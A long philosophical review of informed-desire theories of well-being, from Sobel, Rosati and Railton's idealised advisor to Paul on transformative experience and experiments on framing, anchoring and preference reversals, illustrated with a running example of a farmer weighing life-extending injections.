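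Brandt, Railton and Lewis belong to the subjectivist tradition, which grounds a person's good in that person's attitudes. According to Enoch, subjectivists have a natural reason to count people's actual desires, but doing so gives absurd results, such as that the doomed marriage is good for the woman. Counting informed desires gives better results. But if the good depends on desire, just as the time depends on the reading of the imaginary watch, what was wrong with the uninformed desire? Enoch suspects that subjectivists who turn to informed desires are patching their theory to fit answers they already believe on other grounds.

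Sobel replies that idealisation does track something independent, namely what the options are like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without any view about which flavour should win, and in a double-blind test they don't know which one she is tasting. Their precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking settles which is her favourite. Sobel finds the same idea in Sidgwick, who defined the good by what a person would desire given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it.

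Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is not fully a desire for the thing itself. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him, but he is not like that. So if what matters is whether she wants this marriage, her informed desires are the ones to count. He also disputes the claim that a person's good would be alien to them unless it depended on their actual desires. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the resulting desires would not be his own.

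This seems to me a good answer to the charge of patching, but it justifies less than subjectivists might hope.

Sobel's reasoning supports changes that come from seeing an option more accurately. The councillor's rise from 10 to 12 is a correction if she now has a truer idea of a polluted river, but not if the engineer's repetition wore her down. Gibbard's civil servant had no false picture of the villa, so Sobel's reasoning doesn't support the change in him. The reasoning fits Lewis's imaginative acquaintance better than Brandt's repeated exposure.

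The ice cream test also leaves open whether any final value has changed. The taster presumably always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and she learned which one that was by tasting. Sobel considers this reading and answers that Enoch cannot rely on it, because Enoch demands the same kind of justification for privileging people's basic desires and the means to them. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not settle whether the farmer has acquired a new end or found a new means to an old one.

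Enoch concedes that his objection has less force against philosophers who want to revise ordinary thinking about value rather than describe it, and Sobel notes that many leading idealisers do. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, still has to argue for counting idealised desires over actual ones.

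### Choosing among idealisations

Even if some idealisation is justified, someone has to specify which kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is sympathetic to idealised values, objects that there are many possible procedures and nothing makes one of them the right one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. What is good for her may depend on whether her idealised self has read the novel, and the facts don't determine whether it should have.

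Carlsmith doubts that full information is a sufficient standard, even though it looks neutral. A being that knew everything would be very unlike any human, and different routes to that knowledge might produce beings with different values. Knowing all the facts also would not settle the farmer's conflict between his family and his God, if both matter to him for their own sake.

Letting the farmer choose the procedure himself may not help, because he may be as divided about how to reflect as he is about long lives, and his present opinion about reflection may be wrong. Letting his idealised self choose is circular, since someone must already have picked a way to idealise him. The resulting self's approval of the procedure would prove little, like a convert's approval of his conversion, because the process may have produced the approval.

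This objection most weakens the idea that each person has one true set of informed values to discover. It barely affects cases like Lonnie's, in which almost any reasonable procedure would yield the advice not to drink the milk. Carlsmith allows that idealised selves who disagree about much might still agree in rejecting some options. He suggests treating them as possible advisors and letting the actual person decide which to listen to.

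### What the advisor may recommend

Shemmer argues that Railton's advisor can recommend much less than he seems to. The advisor needs a standard for getting from what he wants for himself to what he wants for the farmer. He can't aim at the farmer's well-being, because the advisor's wishes are meant to define it. Shemmer asks instead that the advice be reasonable and respect the farmer's autonomy, at least to the extent that the farmer, or someone he has good reason to trust, could in principle see why it is justified.

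Shemmer then considers what the advisor might be wishing for. If the advisor wishes that the farmer would simply find himself wanting the injections, he is wishing for an inexplicable break in the farmer's psychology. If he imagines the farmer with all his own knowledge, he is advising a copy of himself rather than the farmer. He might instead wish that the farmer would want the injections on hearing that his informed self recommends them. Shemmer thinks this can work, provided that it would be rational for the farmer to adopt the desire on hearing the advice.

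Advice meets that condition if it rests on facts that others can check and that serve something the farmer already wants or should want. A warning that a glass contains petrol, not gin, easily meets it. But an advisor who had lived to 240 and loved it in a way unrelated to the farmer's present aims could not justify recommending such a long life, because he would have only his experience to offer. Shemmer's own example is a man in the mood for an action film who goes to a good one and has a terrible time, because watching it makes him want something subtler. Most people would say that a drama would have been better for him, but his advisor could not have justified recommending one.

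Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this account of well-being or some of our intuitions about it. If we keep the account, the advisor can correct the farmer's beliefs about means but can rarely give him new ends. The view that informed change is correction then becomes nearly the same as the view that information does not change people's ends.

The force of Shemmer's objection depends on how strictly one reads its demand for justification. People do take advice about experiences they cannot check, as Sobel's visitors do when they ask locals about restaurants. Shemmer could answer that the visitors already want a good meal and have reason to think the locals share their tastes. The farmer has much less reason to think he shares the tastes of a man two centuries older who no longer shares his faith. The objection is therefore weak when the advisor is like the person he advises, and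 stronger the more the advisor's knowledge has changed him.

### Less information

Most of these difficulties come from giving the informed self so much knowledge. Fumagalli avoids many of them by defending only informed preferences that people could actually form. Critics complain that economists who use informed preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with no psychological evidence that it exists. They also say that if the agent is merely hypothetical, it is too different from the actual person to judge that person's welfare. Fumagalli replies that nobody needs to imagine such an agent, because one can state how accurate and consistent preferences have to be and then check which ones qualify.

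He illustrates this with a method due to the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. One option counts as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If choices vary with circumstances irrelevant to welfare, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake. Suppose the farmer refuses the injections when the doctor asks him in the church hall and accepts them when she asks in the clinic. If he had misread the leaflet in the church hall and thought that the treatment caused dementia, the method disregards his refusal. If he understood the leaflet equally well both times, the method leaves it indeterminate whether the injections are better for him.

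This is a sensible way to handle mistakes, and Carlsmith's doubts about all-knowing selves and Shemmer's doubts about their advice do little to weaken it. But it may often give no result for futures that people have never considered, where their answers are likely to depend on the setting and wording of the question.

More information would not always help, even if people could have it. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, considers preferences that people hold after deliberating calmly with all the pertinent facts. Paul, a struggling artist, could go to business school, which would turn him into a successful banker who no longer cares about art. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0, for the worst Paul can imagine, to 1, for the best. A score of 0.8 means that Paul is indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life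 and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

Paul, who has an artist's preferences, gives 0.8 to his present life and 0.3 to the banker's. If he became the banker, he might give the banker's life 1. In this example, nobody deceives or coerces him, and he makes no error before or after the change, so the later score does not correct the earlier one. If the farmer's growing concern for his family is a change of this kind, he will not find out which weights to use by learning more about long lives.

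## The view that full information would change the person who values

Voorhoeve's artist compares only two lives, and his scores still depend on which one he is living. A fully informed person would have to compare every life open to them. In 1994 Sobel argued that this approach to well-being cannot work, because anyone who learned what all those lives are like would no longer be in a position to rank them.

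Fifteen years later, Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch's watch example. That defence is compatible with his earlier position, since it may be good to see an option accurately even if nobody can see every option accurately from one standpoint. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998), he wrote that basing a person's well-being on their preferences is plausible only if a suitably informed standpoint exists, and that the choice of standpoint raises "real difficulties" for such theories.

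### Living every life

Suppose the farmer has two possible lives. In one, he refuses the injections and dies at 80 in the faith he grew up in. In the other, he takes them, stops going to church at 110, and is learning the cello at 240. Sobel's argument against a fully informed advisor for him is roughly as follows.

1. On the full information theory, what is good for the farmer depends on what a fully informed version of him would want for him.
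2. That version must know what each possible life is like, and nobody can judge some lives without having lived them.
3. If he only receives reports of the lives, he therefore lacks some of the information.
4. If he lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives colour his response to the later ones, so he doesn't learn what a later life is like for someone who has lived no other.
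5. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he learns what each is like, but his verdicts come from different standpoints and still have to be combined.
6. So no way of informing him produces a single standpoint from which he can judge all the lives accurately.
7. The theory therefore has no fully informed farmer to consult.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4, which are claims about human psychology. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates step 4 with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If all of a person's possible lives included 1963, the news would shock them in the first life but not in the others. The problem would be worse for the farmer. If he lived the secular life first, he would then sit in church remembering a hundred and thirty years of disbelief, and that experience would be very different from the devout life he is supposed to be sampling.

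Forgetting solves that problem, but the farmer still has to reach an overall verdict. He could do so if he got all his memories back at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike living it. A man who recalls his prayers after losing his faith may remember the words and the cold floor but misjudge what praying meant to him. Sobel also suspects that the procedure might drive the farmer mad. We could require the advisor to be sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through it would be too unlike the farmer to speak for him.

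The other way is to keep the verdicts separate and combine them by a rule. Suppose that at the end of each life, before he forgets it, someone describes the alternatives and he scores them all. A third possible life, in which he dies pointlessly at thirty-five, gives him something to compare them with. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Devout life to 80 | Secular life to 240 | Death at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
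| Scores at the end of the devout life | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Scores at the end of the secular life | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The devout life wins. But in standard decision theory, doubling all of someone's scores doesn't change their preferences, even among gambles. If we double the second row, the sums become 17, 19 and 3, and the secular life wins. We could prevent this by rescaling each standpoint's scores so that its favourite life gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0. The devout life then wins by about 1.43 to 1.25. But this result depends on including early death, a life that nobody was considering, because without it the two long lives tie at 1 each.

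Economists face the same difficulty when they try to add up the welfare of different people. Here it arises within one person, and Sobel's critics and defenders both call it the problem of "too many voices". It can arise even within a single life, because a fully informed person's outlook might change from one year to the next, and picking one moment as authoritative would be arbitrary.

Sobel also worries that the farmer's informed self, having known much better lives, might see the farmer's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the farmer would be better off dead. The farmer's life might be perfectly good in itself, and the informed self would be reacting to how much worse it is than the other lives.

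### Whether the advisor has authority

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, observes that people often think they could evaluate their options if they had enough information about all of them at once. She doubts both that a fully informed advisor is possible and that one would have any authority over the person.

Her argument about authority starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's advisor must be able to empathize with the friends to fully understand how this makes them feel. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what her empathetic advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

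This differs from ordinary ignorance. When Lonnie hears that he is dehydrated, he can see for himself why he should put down the milk. The unsympathetic woman could hear every fact her advisor knows and remain unmoved, because the advisor acquired a capacity as well as facts. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) similarly argues that the informed counterpart would be so different from the original person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motives, even those on the person's behalf, should matter to the person's good.

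Rosati also argues that the idea of the advisor is incoherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't alter the taste buds needed for the other. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to lose. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

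Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such a person to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. He adds that whether real people would care what their advisor wanted is an empirical question. That seems right, but finding that they would care wouldn't settle the matter, because people can care without good reason, as many do about what astrologers want for them. Rosati needs to show that people would have no good reason to listen, and her defenders and critics disagree about how far a person's reasons can extend beyond their present concerns.

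Rosati objects that full information accounts identify a person with their current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are themselves among a person's motives. The unsympathetic woman may wish she were kinder, in which case she already admires her advisor's empathy. This reply works if she has that ideal, but it doesn't help with a woman who is content as she is, or with the farmer, whose ideal is to be the sort of man who dies when God calls him.

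### The same facts presented differently

Even if full information is possible, there may be more than one way to have it. The philosopher David Velleman made this objection to Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988). A person would need a different mind to know everything, and in the passage Campbell quotes, Velleman points out that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". If different alterations lead to different desires, there is no single answer to what the farmer would want if he knew everything. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about idealisation.

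Velleman also objected that Brandt wanted people to represent the facts to themselves vividly, when one can represent a fact vividly in several ways. The farmer could learn what the injections do to an ageing heart from a graph of survival rates, a film of an operation, or an hour beside a man whose heart is failing. The film might put him off the treatment and the hour at the bedside might make him want it, although he would learn the same fact from both. Both are vivid, so he couldn't use Brandt's requirement to decide which desire to count.

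Loeb adds that someone who repeatedly goes over the same information may become bored, bitter or indifferent. For example, a man who has pictured his grandchildren four thousand times may find that they no longer move him, although he knows as much about them as before.

A defender could reply that the correct presentation is the one that best conveys what the option is like. This works for the ice cream, where a taste conveys more than a photograph, but it is harder to apply to the failing heart. The graph conveys how likely the illness is better than the bedside does, while the bedside conveys how it feels. The farmer needs to weigh both to decide, and neither presentation gives him a way to weigh them.

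### Paul on transformative experience

Sobel's argument concerns an imaginary being who lives many lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul found a similar problem in the choices ordinary people make about their own lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks whether someone could rationally choose to become a vampire when all their friends have done so and say that it is marvellous, and that no human can understand what it is like. Her main real example is having a child.

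Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. The choices that trouble her involve experiences that are both, which makes it hard for the farmer to use the earlier scoring formula. If he cannot know what life at two hundred and forty is like, he cannot fill in the xᵢ, which measure how well that life would go by his values. If living that long would change his values, he doesn't know whether to use his present weights, the wᵢ, or the ones he would have later.

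Paul argues that looking up the facts won't help with either problem if the choice is supposed to rest on what the experience would be like for the person making it. She suggests that people can instead choose for the sake of discovery. A couple can decide to have a child because they want to find out what being parents is like and who they will become, or decide against it because they don't. This makes the choice rational again, but someone who is very curious about being a vampire may still want to know whether becoming one is a good idea.

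### Relying on other people

One reply is that the couple can ask parents. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Elizabeth Harman argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about the value of the experience, even if she cannot imagine it. People often do this with less dramatic choices. Richard Pettigrew offers a more formal version in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015). If someone doesn't know how good an outcome would be for them, they can use the reports of similar people to assign probabilities to different answers, as they would with any other unknown fact.

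Suppose ten neighbours much like the farmer have taken the injections. Seven now score their long lives at +12 and three at −10. If the farmer expects to resemble them, his expected score is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−10) = 5.4, so he should take the injections. He still doesn't know what a long life is like, but he has a usable estimate of how well it would turn out.

The estimate depends on whose weights are used. Suppose the farmer assigns −10 to living past his appointed span, and the seven contented neighbours stopped minding about living past theirs at some point in their second century. By the farmer's present weights, each of their lives is worth 2 rather than 12. The expected score becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10) = −1.6, and he should refuse. He can learn from testimony what he would think of such a life after it had changed him, which resolves the first of Paul's difficulties but not the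 second. The vampires' enthusiasm has the same defect, because it comes from people who have already been changed.

Paul has a different objection, that someone who decides on such evidence gives up choosing from their own point of view. This seems less serious. The farmer trusts his vet about his cows without feeling any less a farmer, and it is not obvious why a choice about his own life must rest on his imagination alone. The lack of witnesses is a greater obstacle here. There are millions of parents to ask, but nobody has lived to two hundred and forty, and nobody has lived in most of the societies an interviewer might describe.

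### Whether a judge must live the life

Other philosophers dispute Sobel's second step. In his doctoral thesis *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being* (2006), Anton Tupa argues that an advisor with enough factual knowledge could assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone still knows that kidney stones are dreadful, and passing one would add to her knowledge without improving her judgement about whether to avoid them.

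Tupa's claim is convincing for kidney stones because everyone agrees about them and the doctor can rely on what patients say. But the farmer might ask whether the calm of dying in one's faith is worth a hundred and sixty years of cello practice. A factual description can include how intense the calm is, how long it lasts and what the dying man says about it. The dispute is over whether this leaves out anything that bears on the calm's value. Tupa can say that it leaves out only a feeling of familiarity, while Sobel can say that people regularly change their minds about a thing's value when they experience it, without learning any new facts that they could state.

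Experience may also make someone a worse judge. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, asks whether Sobel's objections apply to coherent extrapolated volition. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky writes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want anyone to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer a procedure that uses his current values to judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied.

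The heroin example shows that living a life isn't sufficient for judging it well. In his second step, Sobel claims only that it is sometimes necessary, so the example doesn't refute that step. But it weakens the amnesia version, which treats a person's judgment of each life while living it as worth collecting. Yudkowsky's alternative also has a drawback. If the farmer judges every future by his present values, he will rate a life without God poorly, however good it is for the man living it, and will lose much of the benefit of being informed. Yudkowsky admits that he has moved the difficulty without removing it.

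He has a neater answer to the worry that the advisor would think the farmer better off dead. People tend to feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, and an advisor who compares the farmer's life with his own sees an enormous loss. If the advisor scored outcomes directly and kept an accurate model of how the farmer would feel, the farmer's life would no longer look like a loss. Another commenter says an advisor with such a wonderful life should recommend raising the farmer to his level, not killing him.

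### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell accepts that the judge must live the lives she compares, and tries to show that she can still compare them. His idealised judge enters a life, forgets everything else while she is in it, and afterwards remembers exactly how each moment felt. She can return to a life as often as she likes. She compares the lives in pairs, judging only which was more satisfying, meaning which felt better on the whole. A life gets two points for each win, one for each pair too close to call, and none for a loss.

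Campbell's points deal with cases where the judge can't tell whether life X felt better than life Y, or Y better than Z, but is sure that X felt better than Z. "Too close to call" can't mean "equal" here, because then X would equal Z. Under Campbell's rule, X gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2 and Z gets 1 + 0 = 1, which puts the three in a sensible order.

Campbell argues that the voices would now agree, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life, and anyone who entered it would feel the same satisfaction. Loeb's worry about repetition no longer applies either, because the judge experiences each life as if for the first time. Rosati's objection that the advisor changes is harder to answer. Campbell concedes that nobody can enjoy a sadist's pleasure and a philanthropist's at the same moment, but he notes that people can prefer chocolate to strawberry even though they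 can't taste the two separately at the same moment.

The method works because Campbell ranks lives only by how they feel from the inside and doesn't claim that the most satisfying life is the best one. He imagines that a person's most satisfying option might be to become a serial killer, and hopes that most people, fully informed of this, would not want it for themselves. The farmer's difficulty is about which life is best, a question Campbell sets aside. If the judge reports that the secular life feels clearly better, the farmer can believe her and still refuse it, because he never thought that God chose the length of his life to maximise his satisfaction.

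### Several advisors and incomplete rankings

Crazy88 and the co-author accept that the advisors will disagree and have them vote. In their model, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a computer would simulate many versions of the farmer, starting from different ages and developing in different directions. Some of these versions would form a parliament, whose members would vote and make trades with each other. No member needs to live more than one life, so amnesia isn't needed, and the vote combines their views.

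They acknowledge that no member of this parliament could compare his own life with all the others, so members may overrate or underrate parts of what they know. Someone must also decide which versions get seats, and simulations this detailed might themselves be people to whom we have obligations. A voting rule also fixes the scale between the rows of the table, and a different rule could elect a different life. The post answers that coherent extrapolated volition has a more modest task than Railton's theory. Railton was defining what is good for a person, so his theory had to be right in every case. A method for estimating what is good for someone can be useful even if it sometimes errs.

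Defenders of the original theory can also stop requiring a complete ranking. They could say that one life is better for the farmer than another if it scores higher from every informed standpoint, and that if neither life does, the two are incomparable. In the table, both standpoints rank the devout life and the secular life above death at thirty-five, but they disagree about which of the two long lives is better, so under this rule neither is better than the other. The rule doesn't require a common scale, because rescaling the scores in either row doesn't change their order. It also allows for the possibility that well-being itself is imprecise.

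This seems the best of the replies, because it takes Sobel's argument seriously and limits the damage, but the damage is still considerable. The farmer wanted help choosing between the two long lives, and the rule doesn't provide it. It only shows that he shouldn't die at thirty-five, which was obvious without a theory.

### Partial information

Sobel and Rosati both criticized theories that require *full* information. Murphy notes that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape their criticisms, and Norlin makes the same point about Rosati. Rosati appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account that required people to know only as much as they are capable of knowing. Fumagalli relies on the same distinction and calls the fully informed version untenable.

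They are right that the argument doesn't carry over unchanged. A farmer who reads a medical report hasn't lived another life or lost the standpoint from which he judges, and he can recognise the man he was the day before. Sobel's seven steps give no reason why he shouldn't have read the report.

But Sobel's reason for distrusting the fully informed self also applies, to some degree, to partly informed people. Murphy quotes his remark that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The farmer values his one life partly because he knows no other. An interviewer would remove very little of that limitation by teaching him the chemistry of ageing, and more by arranging for him to spend a month among contented unbelievers. How safe partial information is therefore depends on what it is about. Facts about what an option leads to change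 the farmer's standpoint little, but close acquaintance with other ways of living may change it more.

If the farmer gets only partial information, somebody also has to choose what to include. Full information would make that choice unnecessary, and neither Murphy's modest requirement nor Norlin's specifies how to make it.

Small amounts of information can also add up to a large change in values. Suppose each evening with the interviewer raises the weight the farmer gives to his family by a fifth. The first evening raises it from 5 to 6, which he would hardly notice and might well approve of. After ten evenings it is about 31, though he is still nowhere near full information and his previous self would have recognised him after each evening.

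## The view that values are partly made while people are being informed

The farmer began his ten evenings with a weight of 5 for his family, but many psychologists would doubt that he had any such number before somebody asked. He has never had to weigh his grandchildren's company against God's timing, so he has had no reason to decide how much of one makes up for the other.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the experiments behind this doubt and argues that people often construct a preference instead of recalling one. For instance, they may start from some number and adjust it, go by whichever feature seems most important, or ignore whatever the options have in common. John Payne and his colleagues call someone who works this way an adaptive decision maker. Slovic opens with a joke, retold by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls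 pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". If the farmer's values likewise don't exist until the interviewer asks about them, the interviewer has nothing definite to preserve.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The first evidence came from a gambling experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the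 lowest price at which they would sell it.

Among the students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing one option but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal. The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them, so they were not just indifferent between the bets.

That experiment used imaginary money. In a later one, 14 students played for real money, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. They still priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher in only 11 per cent of the cases in which they had chosen the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments designed to discredit the finding. They raised the incentives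 and had economists run the sessions, in case the presence of psychologists was affecting people's behaviour, but the reversals persisted.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and doesn't adjust it far enough for the odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting number. Slovic describes a test of a related idea, that people give money more weight when they have to answer in money. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. If the farmer is like these gamblers, the weights in his scoring formula depend partly on how the interviewer asks the question.

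The students may still have had a ranking all along, which prices measured poorly. A later experiment that Slovic describes seems to support this, since overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. But "overpricing" means only that someone named a price for a bet and then preferred that much money to the bet, which doesn't show that the choice was the true preference and the price the mistake.

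### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Daniel Kahneman kept the method of asking the same and changed how they described the options. In their 1981 disease problem, an outbreak will kill 600 people if nobody acts, and participants choose between two programmes. They told one group that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. They told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Both groups were choosing between the same outcomes, but 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain programme and only 22 per cent of the second group did.

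Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that most people were risk averse when outcomes were described as lives saved, preferring a sure outcome to a gamble that was at least as good on average. When outcomes were described as lives lost, most were risk seeking, preferring a gamble that was no better on average than the sure outcome. Psychologists call this a framing effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project that repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples, found the effect again at roughly half its original size.

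Some of the difference may come from how people read the question. If someone takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the two descriptions no longer mean the same thing, and choosing differently is reasonable. But the effect also appears outside epidemic scenarios. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and finds that positive and negative wordings changed moral judgments by about half a standard deviation when different people saw each wording. The literature shows signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduces the estimate.

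Velleman's objection to Brandt concerned vivid presentations. Neither description in the disease problem is especially vivid, yet the wording alone changes people's choices. The groups who read the two descriptions may still have cared about lives equally and had no settled view about gambling with lives.

### Social security numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a cheaper cordless trackball. The students said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95 per cent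 of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary amounts and orderly comparisons "coherent arbitrariness".

The students may have known too little about keyboards, so the next experiment used something people could try beforehand, a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. Ariely and colleagues asked some participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. All of them then named the least they would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups had about as much information as anyone can get about a simple noise, but the price they asked still depended on the amount first mentioned to them.

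Later attempts have had mixed results. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the scream experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The two groups asked for 20 and 25 cents, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.253). Ariely and colleagues had treated answers above a dollar as 101 cents. When Maniadis and colleagues counted such answers at face value, the gap disappeared. They could not reanalyse the original results because the data are lost.

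Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that this replication was too noisy to count as a failure. Nearly half of the answers were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to lower them. The results were also compatible with a large effect.

Attempts to replicate the product experiment have also had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found no significant effect on what people would pay for any of six products, but a Swedish team found one for five out of six. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran new experiments with 392 students and combined the results with earlier ones. They conclude that the effect is real but varies in size, and that differences in procedure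 don't explain the variation. They also note that field experiments, in which people spend money in ordinary settings, have found weak effects or none. An arbitrary number can probably change what people say they would pay, but usually by much less than the keyboard prices suggest.

### Plott's rival hypothesis

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people first answer an unfamiliar question impulsively, then gradually learn what they want through incentives and feedback. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, examine what follows for surveys if anomalies such as preference reversals are errors in what people say they prefer rather than evidence against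 stable preferences.

Both hypotheses are consistent with answers settling when an experimenter keeps asking. Plott thinks they settle because people have found their preference. Ariely and colleagues think people remember their first answer and keep later ones consistent with it. A steady answer is therefore poor evidence for either view, and to tell the views apart, researchers have to look at where the answers settle.

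| When the questions are repeated | If people discover preferences | If people construct them |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that started from different anchors | Move towards the same average | Can stay apart |
| Choices and prices | Come to agree as people learn what they like | Agree only if something pushes people to reconcile them |

Ariely and colleagues tested the first prediction. Over nine rounds of the scream experiment, the two groups' prices did not converge. They then had 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids within each group grew more alike, but groups with a low anchor stayed well below groups with a high one. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents after the low anchor and 59 cents after the high one. The bidders seem to have learned from one another rather than from the noise. This favours the view that values are constructed,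 though there is reason for caution because the first scream experiment has not been clearly replicated.

Results on the second prediction look better for Plott. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the penalties make this result hard to interpret. Suppose a man would rather play the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for $7, let him swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for $4, which leaves him $3 poorer without playing either bet. He can stop losing money by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safe bet. Either change makes him consistent, so he can't learn from the penalty which answer was right.

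Plott may still be right about cheap things that people buy often, such as coffee. But his hypothesis is little help with the farmer, who cannot try out several long-lived societies, learn from his mistakes and then answer again.

### Clean air and seabirds

Valuation surveys for public goods come closer to the farmer's situation. In contingent valuation, economists describe an environmental change, such as protecting a wetland, and ask people what they would pay for it in an imaginary market, though most people have never put a price on a wetland.

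Slovic describes a study in which participants compared better air quality with a better computer. When asked to choose, 41 per cent of them preferred the better air, yet they put a higher price on the computer. Anchors also affect what people say they would pay. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people first said whether they would pay a certain amount to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. The higher that amount was, the more they then offered.

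Another of Slovic's examples involves a trade-off between lives and money. One road safety programme would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the problem with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the first programme would presumably reject it at $55 million. By that reasoning, only 4 per cent of these answers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

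Poe (2016), in *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*, points out that many of the anomalies in contingent valuation surveys also appear in people's actual choices, and he counts this similarity as a strength of the surveys. This defends the surveys as predictions of behaviour, but it doesn't show that they reveal people's underlying values, because actual choices may be constructed too.

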